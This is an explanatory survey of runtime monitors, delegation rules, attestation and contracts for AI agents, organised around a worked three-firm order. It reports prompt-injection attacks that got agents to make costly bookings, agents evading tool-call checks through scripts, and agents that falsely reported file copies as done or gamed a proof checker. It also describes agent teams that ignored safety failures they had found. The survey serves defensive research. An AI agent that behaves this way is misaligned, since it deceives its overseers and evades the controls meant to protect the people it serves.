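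Sometimes the user describes a target without naming it, as in "delete the largest file". The policy then identifies the file from the file listing and requires the agent's choice to match. In the first version, the agent could delete the right file, request a new listing, and then delete the next largest file too. An added rule now blocks a deletion if any listing in the history points to a different file.

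Such exceptions let agents do more, but each adds another way for errors to occur. In three runs that did not repeat the user's request, an attack got the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, and the policy didn't check the user's price limit. The destination check also wouldn't stop the buyer's agent from sending its confidential price limit to the carrier, because the carrier's address is in the order. The buyer would still need R3 to prevent that.

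The 0.9% overstates the remaining harm from tool calls. Of the 43 successes that the benchmark counted in 4,745 attacked runs, 33 were attempts that FORGE had blocked. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involved no tool call for the monitor to check. But FORGE also prevents some useful work. When the provenance policy refused something in a run without an attack, the agent completed the task in only 36 of 151 cases, far below the rate in customer service. A refusal helps if it points to a missing step, but not if it forbids the task itself. The simpler tool list stopped most attacks and reduced task completion by about half as much, so FORGE's extra protection makes most sense where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

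Newer models have replaced all the models in these experiments, and an unprotected agent today may resist more of the attacks, as the unprotected agents in the ActGov tests did. FORGE's guarantee doesn't depend on the model, but a stronger model may change how often the monitor has to intervene and how well the agent recovers.

### A firewall in the agent framework, and its false blocks

FORGE intercepts calls inside the agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that works at the same level with simpler rules. The firewall extracts all the text in a tool call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies the operator's policies. It can allow the call, block it or hold it for up to five minutes while a person decides. It also signs a record of each decision. Nian and colleagues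 point out that only enforcement during a run can both observe actions and create protected evidence of them as they happen.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test set, but these used documented techniques of the kind that the patterns target, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would block new attacks. It wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Like FORGE, Aegis does not check calls made outside the instrumented software.

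A rate of 1.2% sounds low, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one job. Over 200 independent calls, the expected number of false blocks is 200 × 0.012 = 2.4. The chance of having none is

0.988²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Roughly ten out of eleven such jobs would therefore meet at least one false block. With only six errors in the test, the underlying rate is also uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.6%, or from about one to five false blocks in 200 calls.

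In practice the calls are not independent. All six false blocks were of legitimate database queries containing "OR", a word that also appears in a common attack. An agent that never writes such queries might work for weeks without a false block, while one that depends on them could be blocked all day. Retrying wouldn't help, because the firewall would block the same query again. But the operator can fix all of these false blocks with one exception for that tool, as Yuan and colleagues recommend.

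### Checking in the operating system

A check on tool calls can miss what happens after a tool starts. Suppose a company requires its programming agent to run the tests before committing code. The agent writes a script that contains the commit command, then calls a tool to run the script. A check on the tool call may detect only the request to run the script, but the operating system detects the commit command when it starts.

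In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the monitor in the operating system's kernel, where it tracks processes, files and network connections, including those that a script starts. They tested it on 38 rules taken from real software projects. For each rule, they prepared two compliant runs and three violations: one direct, one through a script and one hidden in a file that looked harmless. They counted an outcome as correct if a compliant run continued without wrongful interference or a violating agent returned to compliance.

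ActPlane produced the correct outcome in 75.8% of the 190 cases, compared with 45.3% to 48.9% for three systems that check tool calls. The systems performed about equally on direct violations, and ActPlane's advantage came from cases with scripts and hidden commands. A language model judged the outcomes, but a second set of models gave a similar result, with ActPlane correct in 77.4% of cases.

Explaining a refusal mattered almost as much as where the check was placed. Operating systems usually report only that permission was denied. When ActPlane did the same, it still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agents complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases. When it gave an explanation such as "run the tests first", they complied in 97.7%.

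ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant runs (24%), nearly always because a language model had translated the rule too broadly. This rate isn't comparable with Aegis's 1.2%, because Zheng and colleagues chose compliant runs that came close to breaking a rule. The three tool-level checks made more such errors, between 24 and 28 each. ActPlane slowed the tested workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%.

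Monitoring in the kernel captures more of what a program does but gives less information about what those actions mean. It could detect that the buyer's agent had read the price file and then opened an outside connection, which covers much of R3. It could not enforce R1, because it doesn't read payment amounts. In a test on 361 workplace and personal tasks, 28 of 106 unsafe outcomes still got through, including harmful messages and changes made inside another service. ActPlane can either refuse an operation in advance or kill the process just after the operation, but killing it afterward would be too late for a payment.

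Other designs differ in where they check actions or how they decide whether to allow them. *AgentBouncer* (2026) traces each request made to the operating system back to the tool call that caused it, and explains refusals to the agent. However, it leaves some decisions to a language model, so an auditor may not be able to reproduce them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a design that checks traffic at the network boundary, since most outside effects require an outgoing request. That design also converts messages from other agents into a fixed format, which leaves less room for hidden instructions.

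### A service that remembers earlier requests

The check can also run in a separate service whose approval agents need before acting. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, describes one that gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, the circumstances and the agent's history. At the standard setting, the service approves requests that score up to 39, sends those that score from 40 to 69 to a person and refuses any that score higher.

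In one experiment, an agent made 500 identical requests for a financial transfer, each worth 35 points on its own. A version of the service without memory approved all 500. The version with memory responded as follows:

- It approved the first two at 35 points.
- From the third request, it added 15 points for repetition and sent the next eight to a person.
- From the eleventh, it added another 20 points for the high rate of requests, which brought the score to 70, and refused.
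- After three refusals, it blocked the agent temporarily and so refused the remaining 487.

Only the number of the 500 transfers made them harmful, and the service would have treated a legitimate batch of identical requests the same way. The result therefore does not show that the service can recognise abuse. R1 stops the agent at a total the buyer chose, which is easier to justify to a refused counterparty than a score of 70.

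An early version also counted unrelated requests together. After eleven harmless reads of public data, the service gave a sensitive transfer a score of 70 and refused it. The transfer would normally have scored 50 and gone to a person for review. The corrected version counts requests separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource, which brought the score back to 50. An agent can now avoid the limit on any one resource by spreading its requests over several, but repeated requests to the same resource still lead to human review.

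Memory also creates a timing problem. Two requests to accept a surcharge of 15 might reach the buyer's monitor at once. If both checks read the current total of 980, each calculates 995 and approves, and the buyer ends up committed to 1,010. To prevent this, Fernandez requires the service to handle reads and updates as if they came one after another, and to treat an approval as valid only if its record was saved. Speed depends more on access to this shared memory than on the calculation. When each look-up took 5 milliseconds, capacity fell from 920,000 decisions a second to 470, which would still be ample for a three-firm order.

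The limits apply to each agent separately. In tests with several agents making the same request, each obtained exactly two approvals before the service escalated or refused the rest, so 100 agents would obtain 200 approvals. Similarly, R1's limit of 1,000 holds only if all the buyer's agents share one running total.

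## Passing authority from one agent to another

Delegation means passing a task, and some of the authority to do it, to another agent. The buyer's agent might ask one sub-agent to settle the carrier's surcharge and another to arrange packaging. The main requirement is that an agent must not pass on more authority than it has. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to make payments could ask a sub-agent with a payment tool to make them.

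Agents can break this requirement without anyone intending it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent only part of it. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The tool can't check what the user is allowed to do, so a sub-agent asked only to summarise documents may also be able to change them.

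### Combining two agents' policies

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, work out what a sub-agent may do by combining its policy with that of the agent delegating to it. They treat a policy as a list of components and combine each one separately. If the buyer's agent delegates to a shipping agent, the result might look like this:

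| Component | Buyer's agent | Shipping agent | Shipping agent on this task | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | High | Medium | High | Take the stricter |
| Tools | Read orders, email, pay | Read orders, email, book carriers | Read orders, email | Keep what both have |
| Memory | Order, price file | Order, timetables | Order | Keep what both have |
| Budget | 20 left | Cap of 50 | 20 | Take the smaller |
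| Human approval for surcharges | Yes | No | Yes | Require it if either does |

A higher security profile brings more checks and more detailed logging, but no extra permissions. Applying the stricter of the two agents' profiles to a delegated task prevents "profile laundering", in which an agent avoids checks on a closely guarded task by delegating it to a lightly guarded sub-agent. A task that requires approval still requires it however many times it is delegated. The sub-agent must also keep every record that either agent's policy requires, and follow the stricter rule on when a costly run has to save a usable result.

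Narrowing memory keeps the price file from the shipping agent, so its messages to the carrier can't leak the file's contents. Narrowing tools causes more problems. The shipping agent loses its booking tool because the buyer's agent doesn't have one, even though booking may be the reason for delegating to a specialist. A coordinator therefore needs every tool its specialists will use, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers.

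These operations suit agents that act for the same principal. When the buyer's agent orders a truck from the carrier's agent, the carrier's agent acts on the carrier's authority, so restricting it to the buyer's tools would make no sense.

### Two theorems and their assumptions

Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as strict as each original policy in every component, so delegation never weakens an obligation. They also prove that any other policy satisfying both originals is at least as strict as the combined one, so the combination removes no more authority than the originals require. For tools, both results follow because the overlap of the two agents' lists fits within each list, and any set of tools that fits within both lists must lie within that overlap. An auditor can combine the policies along a chain in any order and get the same result.

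The theorems assume that the policies include every relevant rule, that the monitor has the right facts and that no agent can bypass it. Tripathi and colleagues separate the risk of wrong facts from the risk of a wrong decision:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

The theorems address only the last term.

### Dividing the last 20

Taking the smaller budget works for one sub-agent but fails for two. The buyer has committed 980 of its 1,000, so its agent has 20 left. It delegates the surcharge to the shipping agent and the packaging to another sub-agent, each with its own cap of 50. The rule gives each of them the smaller of 20 and 50, which is 20. The carrier then asks for 15 and the packaging firm for another 15. Both sub-agents are within their limits and accept, which brings the buyer's commitments to

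980 + 15 + 15 = 1,010

This breaks R1, even though each delegation followed the rule. If both sub-agents spent their full limits, the total would reach 1,020.

Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a condition on all the delegations together:

amount the agent keeps + amounts it reserves for sub-agents ≤ amount it has left

The buyer's agent could reserve 15 for shipping and 5 for packaging and keep nothing. If the sub-agents stay within those limits, the total can't exceed 1,000. The packaging agent has to refuse the price of 15 or ask for more money. If every sub-agent follows the same condition when it delegates further, a longer chain can't raise the total above 1,000 either. As with simultaneous surcharges, the system must check the balance and deduct each reservation in a single step.

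Dividing the budget between the sub-agents can leave some of it unused. If the carrier settles for 6, the shipping agent has 9 left over while the packaging agent refuses a price of 8. A shared running total would avoid this, but both sub-agents would have to consult it before every commitment. With a divided budget, each monitor needs only its own agent's limit, and the shipping agent can return what it doesn't use.

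*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the same condition to computing resources and reports no violations of it in its delegation experiment. The paper cites a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. Limits on computing resources are harder to enforce exactly than limits on payments, because a payment request includes the amount in advance, but nobody knows how much text a model will process in a step until the step is over.

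### The cost of stricter delegation

Tripathi and colleagues compared a monitor based on their algebra with one that checked only users' roles and a list of permitted tools. Both handled the same 1,936 actions from 612 runs, and 842 of these actions violated the policy.

| Measure | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Violating actions caught | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Permitted actions wrongly stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
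| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% of checks | 91 ms | 184 ms |
| Delegations that weakened the security profile | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
| Actions with a complete audit record | 71.9% | 98.6% |

Task completion fell by 3.8 percentage points, and false interventions doubled. Of the 798 violating actions that the algebra caught, it refused 619, sent 121 for human approval and redirected 58 towards saving a usable result before the budget ran out.

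In a test where 43% of the actions were violations, the algebra caught 233 more violations than the simpler monitor and wrongly interfered with 23 more permitted actions. If only 1% of actions were violations and the error rates stayed the same, the algebra would catch about 28 more violations in 10,000 actions and wrongly interfere with about 208 more permitted actions. A firm would then have to decide whether the violations were serious enough to justify the interruptions.

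Tripathi and colleagues built the test cases around their own rules, so the fall from 31 weakened profiles to none mainly confirms that the program applies the rule correctly. They trace the 44 missed violations to wrong or missing facts, such as a mislabelled document or an incomplete description of a tool. They leave for future work any tests with many sub-agents working at once, which is when dividing the budget matters most.

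### What a signed token proves

The buyer's monitor can combine the policies of the buyer's own agents, but the carrier can't see those policies. It needs some other evidence that the shipping agent acts for the buyer. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked credentials:

- **User ID token:** identifies the person who delegates. It comes from an identity provider, the kind of service that lets people log in to other sites with a Google account.
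- **Agent ID token:** identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- **Delegation token:** authorises the agent to act for the person, who signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, for example through a hash (a short digital fingerprint), and can state the permitted scope, an expiry time and where to check for revocation.

The carrier can check these tokens to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, identify the person the agent represents and determine whether the agent's permission covers the proposed action. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that already let a calendar app read a user's flight bookings, for example. One drawback is that the identity provider can track which services each agent uses.

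When an agent passes on authority it has received, the new token has to link to the previous one. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), every token contains a scope, an expiry time, a signature and a hash of its parent token, and the chain starts with a human user. If a token is missing, an investigator has to rebuild the chain of responsibility from other evidence.

Recording a chain of delegation doesn't by itself narrow the authority passed along it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's existing token exchange can record who acted for whom, but doesn't calculate a smaller scope at each step. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that works back from the last token to the first, checking each token's signature, whether it stays within its parent's limits and whether anyone has revoked it.

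Such a check follows only one chain. If the buyer's agent signed two tokens for 20 each, both could pass, because neither chain contains the other token. The buyer's agent therefore has to divide the 20 between the tokens before it signs them.

### Permission is not cause

Suppose the two sub-agents did receive tokens for 20 each and the buyer's commitments reached 1,010. The tokens show that both sub-agents had permission to spend, but not what either spent or whether a planted instruction in a delivery note persuaded the shipping agent to accept the surcharge. Both sub-agents stayed within their limits, and the overrun happened because the buyer's agent handed out the same 20 twice, but an auditor would need the trace to establish this.

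Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, attempts to calculate responsibility from the delegations alone. Each delegation has a degree between 0 and 1, which represents the share of decision authority passed on. Suppose the buyer's agent delegates to the shipping agent with degree 0.9, and the shipping agent delegates to a booking agent with degree 0.5. Their shares of responsibility are then

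shipping agent: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

booking agent: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Sun states that the shares add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.9, so the formula works only if the remaining 0.1 stays with the buyer's agent. More seriously, the shares would be the same whether the booking agent entered the wrong amount or the shipping agent gave it the wrong limit. Firms could perhaps use such a formula to agree in advance how to split a loss, but it can't identify who caused one. Sun reports no experiments.

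### Expiry and revocation

An expiry time limits how long a token that was stolen or issued by mistake can do harm, even if nobody notices the problem. The single-session approvals in the drug-safety system described earlier had a similar effect. Delegation can depend on other conditions too. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes authority that applies only in a particular region, or only after several principals have approved it.

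*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why ending authority early is harder. Even if the buyer cancels the shipping agent's task, revokes its token and confirms that its process has ended, the carrier's system may already have queued a booking from the agent and may complete it without checking the token again. The agent may also have used the token to obtain another credential that still works.

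Their protocol closes these gaps in four steps:

1. The buyer records the point at which the authority ends. Nobody can issue new authority under it after that.
2. Every service that could still carry out an action installs a barrier against new actions under the old authority.
3. Each service accounts for what it accepted before its barrier went up, and the services reconcile any messages still in transit between them.
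4. A verifier reports that the authority has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as proof that it has stopped.

In simulated tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through after cancellation alone and after step 1 alone, but failed once the barriers were in place. The buyer can't ensure this without the carrier, because the result is undetermined if a service offers neither a barrier nor reliable evidence. The protocol also doesn't undo a booking the carrier accepted before its barrier went up.

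If the buyer's returns department also uses the shipping agent, shutting the agent down would interrupt legitimate work. VERA, a method covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. Zhu and Wang also require the system to explicitly move any continuing work to the valid authority. Otherwise, the valid authority could hide the agent's continued use of the cancelled one.

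### When nobody checks the whole

Agents with the right permissions can still leave an important check to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. It tested five Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

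The teams' programs caught fewer cases than those of single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 points for the two other models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore can't use a model's capability or its results on another task to predict how a team will behave.

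Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. These differences accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task, but explained their advantage on the recommender task much less clearly.

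Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the teams. The table shows how much each improved the sepsis score on average across the models:

| Change to the team | Gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points |

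The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Naming one made the team test more and fix more of the problems it found. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Adding one didn't increase testing, but seems to have made the programmers more cautious. Each measure alone gave uneven results, and having agents review one another's work was unreliable. The combination worked best, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. The study covers only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

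A safety lead needs broad authority, which can conflict with the rule for combining tools. The project manager in these teams had no file-editing tools, so applying the policy algebra strictly would have denied those tools to the lead and every other programmer. A person could avoid this by authorising the lead directly. In the three-firm order, the buyer could similarly make one sub-agent responsible for problems that R1 to R4 don't cover, such as packaging that is due to arrive after the carrier's truck has left.

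## Making an agreement that parties can rely on without trusting each other

A buyer and a supplier can both gain from a deal even though each has a reason to cheat. The supplier saves money by shipping poor goods, and the buyer saves money by not paying for good ones. If each expects the other to cheat, the deal may never happen. The rules a firm enforces on its own agent help only if the other side can rely on them too.

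### How a binding transfer changes the choice

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side can cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the buyer's first):

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each party gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

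Now suppose that a side that defects alone has to transfer an amount *t* to the side that cooperated. Each side then faces this choice:

| | If the other side cooperates | If the other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | *t* |
| Defect | 5 − *t* | 1 |

If the other side cooperates, cooperating yields more than defecting when 3 > 5 − *t*, which means *t* must be above 2. If the other side defects, any *t* above 1 is enough. A transfer of more than 2 therefore makes cooperation the best choice in both cases. With a transfer of only 1.5, a side would still gain by defecting against a cooperator, because it would get 3.5 instead of 3. Both sides have a reason to sign, since each can expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

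But the transfer has to be binding, because a supplier that has already cheated and collected 5 gains nothing by keeping its promise to hand over 2.5.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applies this idea from economics to AI agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward moves between the agents after particular actions, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically. In one of the five test games, agents collect apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to one another and the apples stop growing. A contract fixes this by transferring reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removes.

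Groups of two, four and eight agents played each game. Groups with contracts earned more in total than groups of selfish agents without them, and more than groups whose agents could only give each other gifts. The one exception was a two-agent game with enough food for both, where there was little conflict to resolve. In the harder games, ordinary training sometimes failed to find good contracts, so Christoffersen and colleagues added a stage in which the agents first practised under many random contracts.

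They also proved that self-interested agents will settle on a contract that maximises their total reward if everyone can observe the whole game and the contracts can be detailed enough. The proof assumes that only one agent can make an offer, and that agent takes the entire gain from the contract. In the game above, it could demand a signing fee of 2, which would give it 5 and leave the other agent with 1, the same amount that agent would get without a contract. If several agents can make offers, the total may fall short of the maximum.

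In these experiments, the simulation recorded every action and transferred the rewards itself, so no agent could break a contract. Firms that deal through agents need another way to enforce their contracts.

### A proof for every action

Courts can order compensation after a breach, but compensation can't undo every harm. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose preventing the breach instead. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through it. Each tool call must come with a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract, and the Airlock runs only calls whose proofs are correct. The procedure is as follows:

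1. **Contract.** The parties sign clauses that must hold at every instant, a goal, and usually a deadline. They may also place money in escrow, which means that the Airlock holds it until the work is done.
2. **Models of the tools.** Each tool comes with a description of every state that a call might lead to. This includes errors, partial results and changes that others make while the call is running.
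3. **Statement.** When the agent requests a call, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove about it.
4. **Proof.** The agent writes the proof, or gets another program to write it, in a formal language such as Lean.
5. **Check.** A small program checks each step of the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets the reason and can try again.
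6. **Settlement.** When the agent proves that the goal holds, the Airlock releases the escrow without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, it closes the contract and refunds the money.

The statement in step 3 covers every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see. For each one, the agent has to prove two things about the call:

- the tool's model contains at least one possible result *s′*;
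- every possible result *s′* in the model satisfies the clauses.

Without the first condition, a call the model doesn't cover would pass, because "every result satisfies the clauses" is trivially true when there are no results. The agent doesn't need to know the whole current state, but its proof has to hold for every possible value of the parts it can't see.

The Airlock has to form the statement itself, because an agent that supplied its own statement could choose one that is easier to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a Lean submission system in which agents changed the notation so that the checker approved a trivial statement.

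Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is usually quick, so this arrangement leaves the search to the agent. The world may change during the search, so the proof must also cover changes that could happen before the call runs, up to a limit that the agent states in its request. After that, the proof expires. In the meantime, a control routine keeps the contract within its clauses and closes it if waiting any longer could break one.

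### The travel contract

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses. Commitments, including fees, may not exceed 2,000 euros, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. No formula can rate a hotel, so the parties agree on a particular language model and prompt, whose output counts as the rating. The Airlock holds the passport and 300 euros in escrow, which the agency earns if it books all three nights and the consulate grants the visa within 30 days.

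The agency's agent in the example is dishonest at first:

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Refused | The hotel has no recorded rating |
| Ask for a rating, then ask again | 5 both times | The Airlock returns the recorded rating |
| Get a rating for the Hotel Aurora, then book one night for up to 900 | Allowed | The rating is 8 and the total is 900 |
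| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused | The address isn't the consulate's |
| Claim the 300 | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Claim the 300 after the bookings and the visa | Paid | The goal holds |

In the model, the Aurora booking either fails and the total stays at 0, or succeeds and the total rises to at most 900. Both totals are within the budget of 2,000, the rating is high enough and the passport hasn't moved, so the proof is short. The agent could then book two nights at 500 each, for a total of 1,900. A fixed limit of 600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would reject this good plan.

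A monitor that keeps a running total, like the one for R1, would allow the plan too. An ordinary monitor could make every decision in the table, because each requires only a comparison or a look-up. Proofs become more useful when a clause is so complex that no program can decide every case, because the Airlock can still check a proof about one particular call. The session is an illustration, and Ciliberto and colleagues report no tests of how often agents find the proofs they need, how long this takes or how many harmless calls fail for lack of a proof.

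Escrow is useful even with simple clauses. In the three-firm order, the buyer could place the 900 in escrow, to be released on proof that the signed inspection record exists. This would protect the supplier from a buyer that accepts the goods and doesn't pay, and the buyer from paying for an uninspected delivery.

### The guarantees and who answers for them

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once a contract starts, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. They also prove that the Airlock pays out only if the goal holds when settlement begins, and that a contract with a deadline starts to settle or terminate by that deadline. They don't prove that the agent will finish the job, or that the bank will complete a transfer the Airlock has ordered.

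The guarantees depend on seven assumptions. The parties can agree before signing who is responsible for each, and the last column shows one way to divide the responsibility.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | The checker's developers |
| Coverage | The models include everything a call can lead to | The tools' developers and the services they use |
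| Start and control | The contract starts within its clauses and stays there between calls | The author of the control routine, who has to prove it before the start |
| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | The Airlock's operator |
| Fidelity | The records correctly describe the world | The hotels, banks and other services |
| Adequacy | Keeping the clauses gives the protection the parties want | The parties |
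| Isolation | The agent has no other way to act | The Airlock's operator |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, so the parties don't have to repeat the assessment when they change agents.

Payments show what fidelity takes in practice. Suppose the buyer's records counted only payments for which a receipt had arrived. After ordering payments of 900 and 80, the agent would still appear to have 1,000 to spend. In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the Airlock therefore records each payment's upper limit before it sends the instruction to the bank. The amounts then satisfy

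amount charged ≤ limit given to the bank ≤ amount recorded

for every payment. If the recorded amounts add up to no more than 1,000, so do the charges, including any that arrive after the contract has closed. But this works only if nobody else can issue payments from the account and the bank never charges more than the limit. The Airlock can ensure the first by keeping the account's credentials to itself. The second is up to the bank.

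Ciliberto and colleagues also wrote their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, which checked them. Errors in the reasoning from the assumptions to the guarantees are therefore very unlikely. But Lean can't check whether the bank respects its limits.

The construction covers one agent under one contract. The buyer could use it to hold its own agent to R1. R4 is harder because it involves three agents. Each firm could forbid its agent to act on a new delivery date without all three confirmations, but the theorems don't cover the three contracts together. Ciliberto and colleagues defer subcontracts and resource sharing among agents to a second paper.

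### Checking that the agreed program is running

A supplier that relies on the Airlock has to know that the computer is running the agreed program unaltered. Some processors can show this through remote attestation, in which they sign a report on the software inside a virtual machine. They can also encrypt the virtual machine's memory so that even the cloud company hosting it can't read or change the contents.

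Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use such processors in a system called Omega, which runs agents in the cloud and checks their actions against a policy. An outsider verifies it as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the first program it loads. That program hashes each later component and stops the start-up if a hash differs from the expected value.
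2. The outsider sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the first program's hash, the random number and the hash of a newly created encryption key. Omega sends this report with the later hashes and a similar report on the graphics processor that runs the language model.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the agreed software, then uses the key to set up an encrypted connection.
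5. After each task, Omega sends a shorter report that links the result to the agent's code, model, policy and input.

The random number shows that the report is new, and the key ensures that the outsider is talking to the machine the report describes. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of this work, and covering a task's input and output adds about 0.2 seconds.

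Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that a successful check gives the user a secure connection to a genuine Omega system, even if an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports can be trusted. Omega doesn't protect against physical attacks on the hardware, or against attackers who infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The prototype they tested also lacked the measured start-up in step 1 and the hardware barrier meant to separate the agents from the program that checks them. The tests show that attestation is fast enough for many business deals, but not that the whole chain resists an attack.

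With FORGE, the supplier and the carrier couldn't see whether the buyer's monitor intercepted every action. Attestation at least lets them confirm which monitor is running. Somebody they trust still has to read its code, because a matching hash only shows that the program is the agreed one. The buyer could also run a second agent on another computer with access to the same bank account. The attested machine therefore has to be the only one that holds the account's credentials.

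### Checking that the goods were inspected

Attestation can't show whether anyone has inspected 90 units in a warehouse. R2 leaves this to an inspector, who signs a record. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) develops the same idea into a general method, modelled on institutions such as medicine. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug doesn't have to justify every thought behind the prescription, but needs a valid licence that others can verify.

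In this method, the agent has no power to carry out the action itself. It collects evidence and brings it to a separate program, the hub, which decides. For R2, this would work as follows:

1. The buyer's agent asks the hub to pay 900 for the goods. The hub gives the request a random number and replies that it needs a record from the inspector.
2. The agent passes the number to the inspector's system, which looks up the result and signs a record of it. The signature also covers the request number and an expiry time.
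3. The hub checks the signature against the inspector's public key, which it already has on file. It also checks the request number and the expiry time.
4. The hub applies the rule, makes the payment if the rule allows it, and stores the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

In the notation used earlier, R2 becomes

```
Inspected(p, g) :- InspectionRecord(r, g), SignedBy(r, inspector),
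                   ForRequest(r, p), NotExpired(r).
Allow(p)        :- PayForGoods(p, g), Inspected(p, g).
```

The last two conditions of the first rule are new. They stop the agent from using a record that the inspector signed for another payment, or one so old that the goods may have deteriorated since. The buyer still needs a separate rule against paying twice, because the agent could make a second request for the same goods and the inspector could truthfully sign again.

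When the hub carries out an action, it issues a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence for a later action. For example, the supplier's agent could require the receipt for the payment of 900 before it activates the warranty. The supplier then doesn't have to rely on a message from the buyer's agent that the payment has gone out.

The signature proves that the inspector's key signed the record. The record may still be false if the inspector was careless or bribed, or if someone stole the key. The buyer and the supplier still have to agree on an inspector they both trust, though this is easier than trusting each other's agents. Collecting signatures also takes time, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the method for high-stakes actions, not routine ones. A prototype exists, but Salfeld-Nebgen reports no measurements of its speed or reliability.

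### Letting an independent program decide when the work is done

Payment on completion also needs a reliable way to tell when the work is complete. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested how far an agent's own report can be relied on for this. They asked agents based on seven models to use a real data service to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds and confirm that it arrived. A separate program, which the agents couldn't influence, checked the site every three seconds until the deadline. It returned a verdict of fulfilled, violated or not determined, and never counted a failed check as success.

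In 56 ordinary runs, 33 copies arrived in time and 23 didn't. The agents reported success in 21 of those 23 failures. They had usually looked before reporting. In six cases an agent saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway, and in five it took the service's acceptance of the request as proof of arrival. Orzechowski and colleagues also compared other ways of deciding:

| Basis for the decision | Failures accepted (of 23) | Successes not accepted (of 33) |
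|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 |
| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 1 |
| A language model that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 |
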